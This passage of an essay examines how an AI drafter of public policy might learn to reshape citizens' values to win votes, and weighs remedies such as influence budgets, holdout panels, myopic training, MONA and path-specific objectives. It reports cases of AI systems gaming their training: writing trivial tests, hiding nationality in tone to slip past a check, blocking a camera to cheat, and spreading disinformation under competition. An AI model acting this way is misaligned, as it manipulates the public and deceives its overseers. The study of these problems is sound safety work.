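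An inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened if the learner had never acted, removes that problem but creates another. In one test, the learner earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. It collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the learner had never acted. Similarly, a drafter that won approval for a toll people came to like might turn them against it again, to return opinion to the baseline and avoid the penalty.

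Krakovna and colleagues therefore favoured a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the learner's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped only that action. This penalises each change once, so the learner gains nothing by undoing it later. But a learner that puts a vase on the conveyor belt hasn't broken anything yet, so the comparison also has to project both cases into the future. Public opinion can take time to change too. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge was higher the year after the trial than during it.

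Stepwise comparisons also make slow drift easy to overlook, because every earlier shift becomes part of the next baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest limits that would catch it. They define Δ(t) as the gap in round t between people's expected preferences with the AI system and their expected preferences under a baseline, and require

Δ(t) ≤ δ in every round, and ΣΔ(t) ≤ B over all rounds

If a drafter moves the public 1 point further from the baseline each round, Δ is 1, then 2, then 3. A limit of δ = 5 stops it in the sixth round. Without that limit, the gap is 20 points by the twentieth round and the running total is 210, so B has to allow for how long a shift lasts as well as its size. Because the formula compares expected preferences, the gap would be zero if the drafter moved half the public 10 points one way and the other half 10 points the other way.

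Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open but suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. For an AI drafter, the equivalent baseline would be the same city with human drafters, who also shape the public. Kanwal and Tran add that the problem gets harder when many people influence one another, as citizens do.

### Panels, regions and repeated votes

Large websites measure the gradual effects of changes by withholding those changes from some users. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how Facebook runs thousands of tests every day but keeps a holdout group that sees none of the changes, so that it can measure their combined long-term effect. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe experiments on whether search adverts changed users' own tendency to click on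 adverts. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind their post, found that the quality of earlier adverts drove this change. A drafter's bad proposals might likewise make citizens less receptive to its later ones.

A city could copy this method by randomly choosing a panel of citizens to receive short neutral summaries, written by someone other than the drafter, instead of the drafter's text and chatbot. Every few months, the panel and a comparison group would answer the same questions. The difference between their answers would measure the effect of the drafter's arguments, but would understate it if panel members heard those arguments from their neighbours.

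But enacted policy also affects panel members, who pay the toll and wait half an hour for the bus like everyone else. In Stockholm, changed beliefs about whether the charge worked explained little of the rise in support, so support might have risen almost as much in a panel shielded only from official arguments as in the rest of the city. Comparing the two would then have shown little effect despite the large rise. The comparison could therefore fail to detect the drafter's strongest means of changing people.

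Introducing the drafter in different regions at different times, in random order, would help with that. Regions with the drafter would also have its laws, so comparing them with regions still waiting would measure their combined effect. Staggering works for tolls and bus budgets but not for national laws, which apply everywhere at once. News also crosses regional borders, and the comparison ends when the last region gets the drafter, perhaps long before values have finished changing.

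Divided Germany shows how slow such changes can be and how hard they are to measure. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did after reunification, and estimated that the two groups would take one to two generations to converge. Communism may not explain the whole difference. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, point out that the two regions already differed before the Second World War, and that the fifth of the East's population who fled before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 were not a random sample. Introducing drafters in random order would deal with earlier differences between regions, but people could still move away afterwards, as they did from Curley's Boston.

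If a whole country gets the drafter at once, researchers can compare it with a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that the average resembles that country before it got the drafter. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, used this method, called synthetic control, to estimate how reunification affected West Germany's economy.

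Suppose support for road charges is 40% when the drafter arrives. Support in two other countries is 42% and 37%, and averaging them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the same 40%. Ten years later, support in those countries is 45% and 38%, so the baseline is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 38 = 42.2%. If support at home is now 50%, the estimated shift is 7.8 points.

A match on a single past figure would prove very little, so the method needs answers to the same survey questions over many years. It also needs countries without a similar drafter, which would become scarce if the technology spread. Mendez notes in *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals* that the classic version of the method gives a single estimate with no range of uncertainty, though newer versions include a range.

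A cheaper method is to put old proposals to the vote again. If 52% supported a €4 toll in the drafter's first year and 64% support the identical text in its sixth, better drafting can't explain the rise. Voters would need to compare the toll with the same fallback as before, even if the law had since changed. A repeated vote captures the influence of enacted policy as well as arguments, but it also reflects rising fuel prices, new voters and other changes over those five years. Repeating votes on subjects the drafter never touched would give some idea of the general drift in opinion.

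In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. For comparison, a control group answers without taking part in the discussions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, had 202 participants from across the United States and 273 controls.

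*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used earlier polls of this kind as a yardstick for AI influence. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, three-quarters of them about policy and the rest about travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation had, and the travel conversations didn't. But deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Average shifts can therefore look alike even when the public has changed in different ways.

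A similar test for a drafter would show whether citizens moved in the direction they would have taken after hearing several sides. Hewitt and colleagues warn that old polls go out of date, and they left out immigration for that reason. They also note that somebody has to choose the briefing material. The city shouldn't give that job to its drafter. People who deliberate after ten years of the drafter's policies will already have been affected by them.

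### How many people it takes

Even with a good comparison group, small shifts are hard to detect. Suppose a city wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d between two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If a proportion p of people support the policy, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

With support near 50%, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 people in each group, and a 1-point difference takes about 39,000. By the same calculation, comparing the final answers of the 202 participants and 273 controls in the Stanford poll would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more on a yes-or-no question.

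Real surveys often need more people than the formula suggests. One of the 2026 polls in Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* questioned 500 adults in Colorado and had a margin of error of 6.3 points, compared with 4.4 for a simple random sample of that size. Pollsters give some answers extra weight to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the result less precise. With the same loss of precision, a survey would need about 20,000 people instead of the 9,800 given by the formula. The Colorado poll's response rate was only 8.8%, and a larger sample would not correct the result if people who distrusted the drafter were less likely to reply.

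Questioning the same people repeatedly can reduce the sample size needed. If the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers is 0.8, comparing the two groups' changes takes about 3,900 people in each group instead of 9,800. The advantage disappears once the correlation falls to 0.5, which is more likely over ten years than over one.

Regional comparisons need many towns to detect a small effect, even if pollsters interview every resident. If changes in opinion vary between towns for reasons unrelated to the drafter, with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 98 towns with the drafter and 98 without it. Few countries would run a trial on that scale.

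Slow drift is easier to detect by comparing each new poll with the first one than with the previous one. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the change between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4. If a drafter moves opinion by 1 point a round, each comparison with the previous poll has only about a 7% chance of detecting the change, even though opinion moves 20 points over 20 rounds. Comparing each poll with the first would give an 80% chance of detecting the drift by the seventh round, provided the city kept asking the original questions.

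## Training and institutions that remove the incentive

Surveys can detect a drafter's influence only after it has happened, and only if it is fairly large. A drafter that had nothing to gain from changing people's values would be safer. Some remedies change how developers train the drafter, and others change the institutions around it.

### Shortening the horizon

If training counts only the current vote, a drafter gets no credit for making the next one easier to win. Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify three effects of shortening the horizon, one of which makes the problem worse.

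A short horizon limits what a system can learn to do. If it takes five rounds to talk a public out of wanting frequent buses, training that covers two rounds can't teach the tactic. A short horizon also weakens the incentive to influence people, because influence often lowers approval at first and raises it only later. But it can also hide the long-term harm from influence. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less afterward. A recommender trained to maximize only the next click will keep showing clickbait, while one trained on later clicks as well has an incentive to stop. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

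The drafter's version of clickbait is a text that promises too much. Suppose it wins 65% of the current vote, but disappointed citizens give the next proposal only 50%. With the earlier figures for the plain and moralising toll texts, the results are:

| Text | Current vote | Next vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Overpromising | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| Moralising | 50 | 75 | 125 |

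Myopic training favours overpromising, and training that counts both votes favours moralising. Neither favours the plain text.

Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem for recommenders, where a horizon long enough to remove clickbait may also let the system learn to make users addicted. In one contrived example, influence is the best strategy exactly when the horizon is odd. A developer therefore can't assume that a shorter horizon is always safer, even without an outer loop that undoes the limit.

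### Foresight from an overseer

Myopic training also discourages good long-term policy. A drafter scored only on the current vote would have had no reason to propose Stockholm's trial, which most people opposed beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to restore foresight without restoring the incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits each action only with the reward of its own step, but that reward has two parts:

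r = r(immediate) + r(approval)

The second part is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. A drafter trained this way could earn credit for proposing a trial period because a panel of experts expected the trial to help. A tactic the panel didn't understand would earn nothing extra, even if it would have won votes for years.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its programs passed these but did badly on better tests. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on the better ones.

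In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model, unlike the MONA model, learned to convey nationality through tone without naming it. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt.

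The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

These are toy problems, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. MONA gives up clever strategies that the overseer can't follow. It also doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, so a drafter could still overpromise in the current vote or write proposals that flatter the overseer.

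The greatest difficulty for a drafter is that the overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the loan model later decided, the coded tone came back, even though training was still myopic. An overseer who simply forecast the next vote would likewise rate the moralising text highly. The paper lists prediction markets as a possible source of approval but warns that traders may notice a trick and bet on its success without reporting it.

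The overseer also has to be good at the job. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with one that learned from examples. The best run never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain the result. A human panel would bring its own values, and if its members thought people ought to dislike driving, they might knowingly reward the moralising text.

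### Cutting the path through citizens' values

An earlier method keeps the long horizon and changes what counts toward the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. It suggests that a person's political beliefs might be an example. Few people would trust an official list of correct beliefs, so the method removes the incentive to influence a person's beliefs in any direction.

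A proposal can raise later approval by three routes:

proposal → law in force → approval

proposal → **[cut]** citizens' values → approval

proposal → law in force → **[cut]** citizens' values → approval

Cutting a path means calculating the score as if citizens' values had developed as they would have under some default action. If the default is the plain toll text, the moralising text scores its actual 50 in the current vote but only 60 in the next, because the calculation excludes the text's effect on citizens' values. Its total is 110, against 120 for the plain text, and adding more rounds doesn't help the moralising text.

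The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0, person falls in | Nothing happens |

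An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing, and it takes the long way for a reward of 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. In a version where the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocks the person in by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

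Most cities would want this flexibility. If a new tram line made people more supportive of tolls, the drafter should respond. But it would respond the same way to a change it had caused by accident, so a series of accidents could still change policy substantially.

The cut also has to be in the right place. If the city treated citizens' trust in the drafter as delicate, the overpromising text would no longer lose points for the disappointment it caused and would score 65 + 60 = 125. If the city protected values but not turnout, the drafter could still gain by wearing out its opponents until they stopped voting.

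A harder problem is that nobody can observe the score directly. Beyond a single step, experiments can't isolate the effect that runs along one path, because researchers can't have citizens live under a toll for a year yet keep the values they would have had without it. Calculating the score therefore requires a simulator, and the learned model in Carroll and colleagues' recommender work underestimated one actual preference shift by more than half.

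Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a site may fairly win loyalty by serving readers well. They applied the cut to the outer loop by scoring each recommender as if readers' interests had not responded to it. This slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. With context swapping, interests drifted less at first but more by the end, because it slowed early learning and later made the recommenders more accurate.

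### Changes the drafter makes by accident

Even random recommendations caused some drift in that test, because the simulation assumes that readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing an incentive can't prevent side effects like this. For the same reason, Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence broadly. Under their definition, a system has such an incentive if every optimal strategy changes people, even if the system gains nothing from the change.

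Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only where the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Their untested hypothesis is that political preferences may be stable in this sense, since most people can think critically and already face pressure from many directions.

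The persuasion experiments give it some support. Eight weeks of hints barely moved opinion, and most of the effect of deliberate persuasion faded within months. But support for Stockholm's charge, an enacted policy, nearly doubled in about two years without any AI system trained to build that support. This isn't a clear counterexample, because stability allows change that is unlikely to be harmful, but it shows how far an ordinary policy can move opinion.

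The suggestion also relies on people hearing from many sides, which they would do less if a single drafter wrote every proposal for a decade. Proposals that look harmless may also share a harmful tendency. If small cuts to bus services pass more easily than tax rises, a drafter that optimizes only for winning the current vote will keep proposing cuts, and people may get used to longer waits for buses.

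### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would allow the AI to influence the public's preferences, but only up to a cap in each round and a limit on the total across rounds. The penalty on measured shifts discourages influence without setting a maximum.

The incentive remains below those limits. A drafter allowed to shift opinion by 5 points does best to shift it wherever that wins the most votes, and 3 points are enough to pass a toll with 48% support. The cap also allows larger swings than it seems to, because it limits the distance from the baseline rather than the change since the last round. A drafter could hold opinion 5 points above the baseline one year and 5 points below it the next.

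The total budget has the opposite fault, since it counts a lasting change again in every round. Suppose the budget is 20 points and a toll wins people over, permanently raising support by 4. The budget runs out after five rounds, and from then on the drafter can comply only by turning people against a toll they like.

A cap of 1 or 2 points would be hard to enforce, because only very large surveys can detect such small shifts. Several drafters could also push the same way while each stayed within its own limit, so the budget would have to cover all of them together, and they might then race to use it up.

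Kanwal and Tran's rule about facts looks easier to enforce. It requires that errors in the beliefs underlying people's preferences not be expected to grow. An auditor could check a drafter's claims about traffic against traffic counts without deciding what anyone should value. An auditor applying the rule would catch the overpromising text but not the moralising one.

### Moving drafters between cities

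Context swapping suggests an institutional remedy, in which each drafter moves to a different public after every vote. In the earlier ten-city example, two drafters moralised and came out ahead. Suppose instead that every drafter moves to the next city after each vote, and that neither moralising drafter directly follows the other. From the second vote on, the moralising drafters win 50%, while plain drafters win 75% in a city that a moralising drafter has just left and 60% elsewhere. A company that copies the best performers will then copy plain drafters.

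This works only if the drafter that benefits belongs to someone else. Suppose cities draw their drafters at random, and one company supplies a share m of them. Its moralising text loses 10 points now and gains 15 in the next vote, but the company collects that gain only if the next drafter is also its own. On average, the text pays if

15m > 10

so the company needs more than two-thirds of the market. If the message lasted long enough to add 40 points over many later votes, a quarter of the market would be enough. Rotation is therefore weakest against the most lasting changes, and it could fail entirely if most cities used models from one or two companies.

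Cities would also lose local knowledge, because each drafter would move on after a single vote. A country has only one national public, so it could only alternate drafters between proposals. Each drafter would still benefit from any change in the public's preferences that lasted until its next turn.

### Rival drafters

Having drafters compete for the same vote would sometimes help. Competition reduces the reward for making the public easier to please in general, because rivals share the benefit. If one drafter persuades people that driving is antisocial, for example, every rival proposing a toll benefits too. But competition increases the reward for making the public prefer one particular drafter. A drafter that convinced citizens to trust only its own figures would keep the whole benefit.

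Competition can affect the texts themselves. In El and Zou's simulated elections, training on the winning statements made disinformation more common. The researchers compared harmful content before and after training in ten cases across sales, elections and social media. Harmful content increased in nine, and bigger competitive gains usually went with bigger increases in harm.

Voters in these contests saw both statements, but neither writer could answer the other. Real rivals could expose a false traffic forecast, which is the best argument for having them. They would find it harder to expose a shift in values, because they couldn't use traffic counts to refute the message that driving is antisocial.

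Competition between drafters also creates an outer loop of selection, because losing drafters go out of business and others copy the winners. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations failed their tests more often, so a market with dozens of drafters might select for preference shaping more strongly than one with two.

### Choosing drafters without their approval records

A city could forbid its council from choosing or renewing a drafter based on the drafter's long-run approval. This addresses the outer loop most directly, but banning only the use of long records would be too narrow, because even a single vote partly reflects how the drafter has already changed its public.

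The comparison should therefore use a public that none of the candidates has influenced. An established moralising drafter wins 65% of the vote in its own city, while a plain drafter wins 60% in another. When the same fresh panel of citizens judges both, the moralising drafter wins 50% and the plain drafter 60%. A city could run this test without a simulator by using a few thousand volunteers from somewhere else.

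However, the overpromising drafter would win that contest with 65%, because the panel never lives with the results. The city would also need a long-run record of whether each drafter's promises came true, rather than of how much people approved. Even then, a ban would be hard to apply to everyone who matters, since mayors read polls and companies decide in private which version of a model to release.

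### Separating the author from the advocate

Kanwal and Tran distinguish a system's actions from the way its designers present them to people. A city could make this distinction a rule by having the drafter write only the law, while someone else writes the explanation, names the policy and runs the chatbot that answers questions. This would remove the moralising text and most of the persuasion that the chatbot experiments measured.

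This would fail if the advocate's pay depended on approval, because the incentive would move to the advocate. Pay could instead depend on how well readers understood the proposal, as measured by a short quiz.

A drafter trained on the resulting votes might still learn to influence the explanation. In the MONA loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained writer could steer a separate, unchanging decision-maker through tone alone. A drafter might similarly learn which phrases in a bill make a neutral summariser describe it warmly. Separating drafting from explanation also doesn't stop enacted policy from shaping preferences through its effects, which in Stockholm seem to have mattered more than any argument.

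### Scoring results chosen in advance

Finally, a city could stop rewarding approval and instead reward results chosen beforehand, such as shorter journeys and cleaner air. The drafter would then gain nothing directly from a public that was easier to please. But a proposal has to pass before it can have results, so the drafter would still need votes. Like the earlier drafter with a fixed bus programme, it could get them by changing what people want. It might have more reason than before to shape opinion, because a single yes vote could produce good results for years.

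Results also take time to arrive, so crediting the drafter with them would mean lengthening its horizon. The loan experiment showed that basing an overseer's approval on outcomes can bring back the problem even without a longer horizon. Fixed targets, like scoring by people's initial values, would also give the drafter a reason to talk citizens out of a change in priorities, for example if they came to care more about noise than about journey times.

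The drafter could be rewarded for accurate forecasts instead of for winning votes. For each proposal, it would publish what it expected to happen to traffic and costs if citizens voted yes and if they voted no, and the city would later check whichever forecast applied. A no vote would then not reduce the drafter's reward. But rewarding accurate forecasts also creates an incentive to change people. The outer loop on the simulated news site selected recommenders only for how accurately they predicted clicks, and readers' interests still changed more. The drafter would also do best with dull proposals whose effects were easy to predict, so people would still have to decide which proposals deserved a vote.
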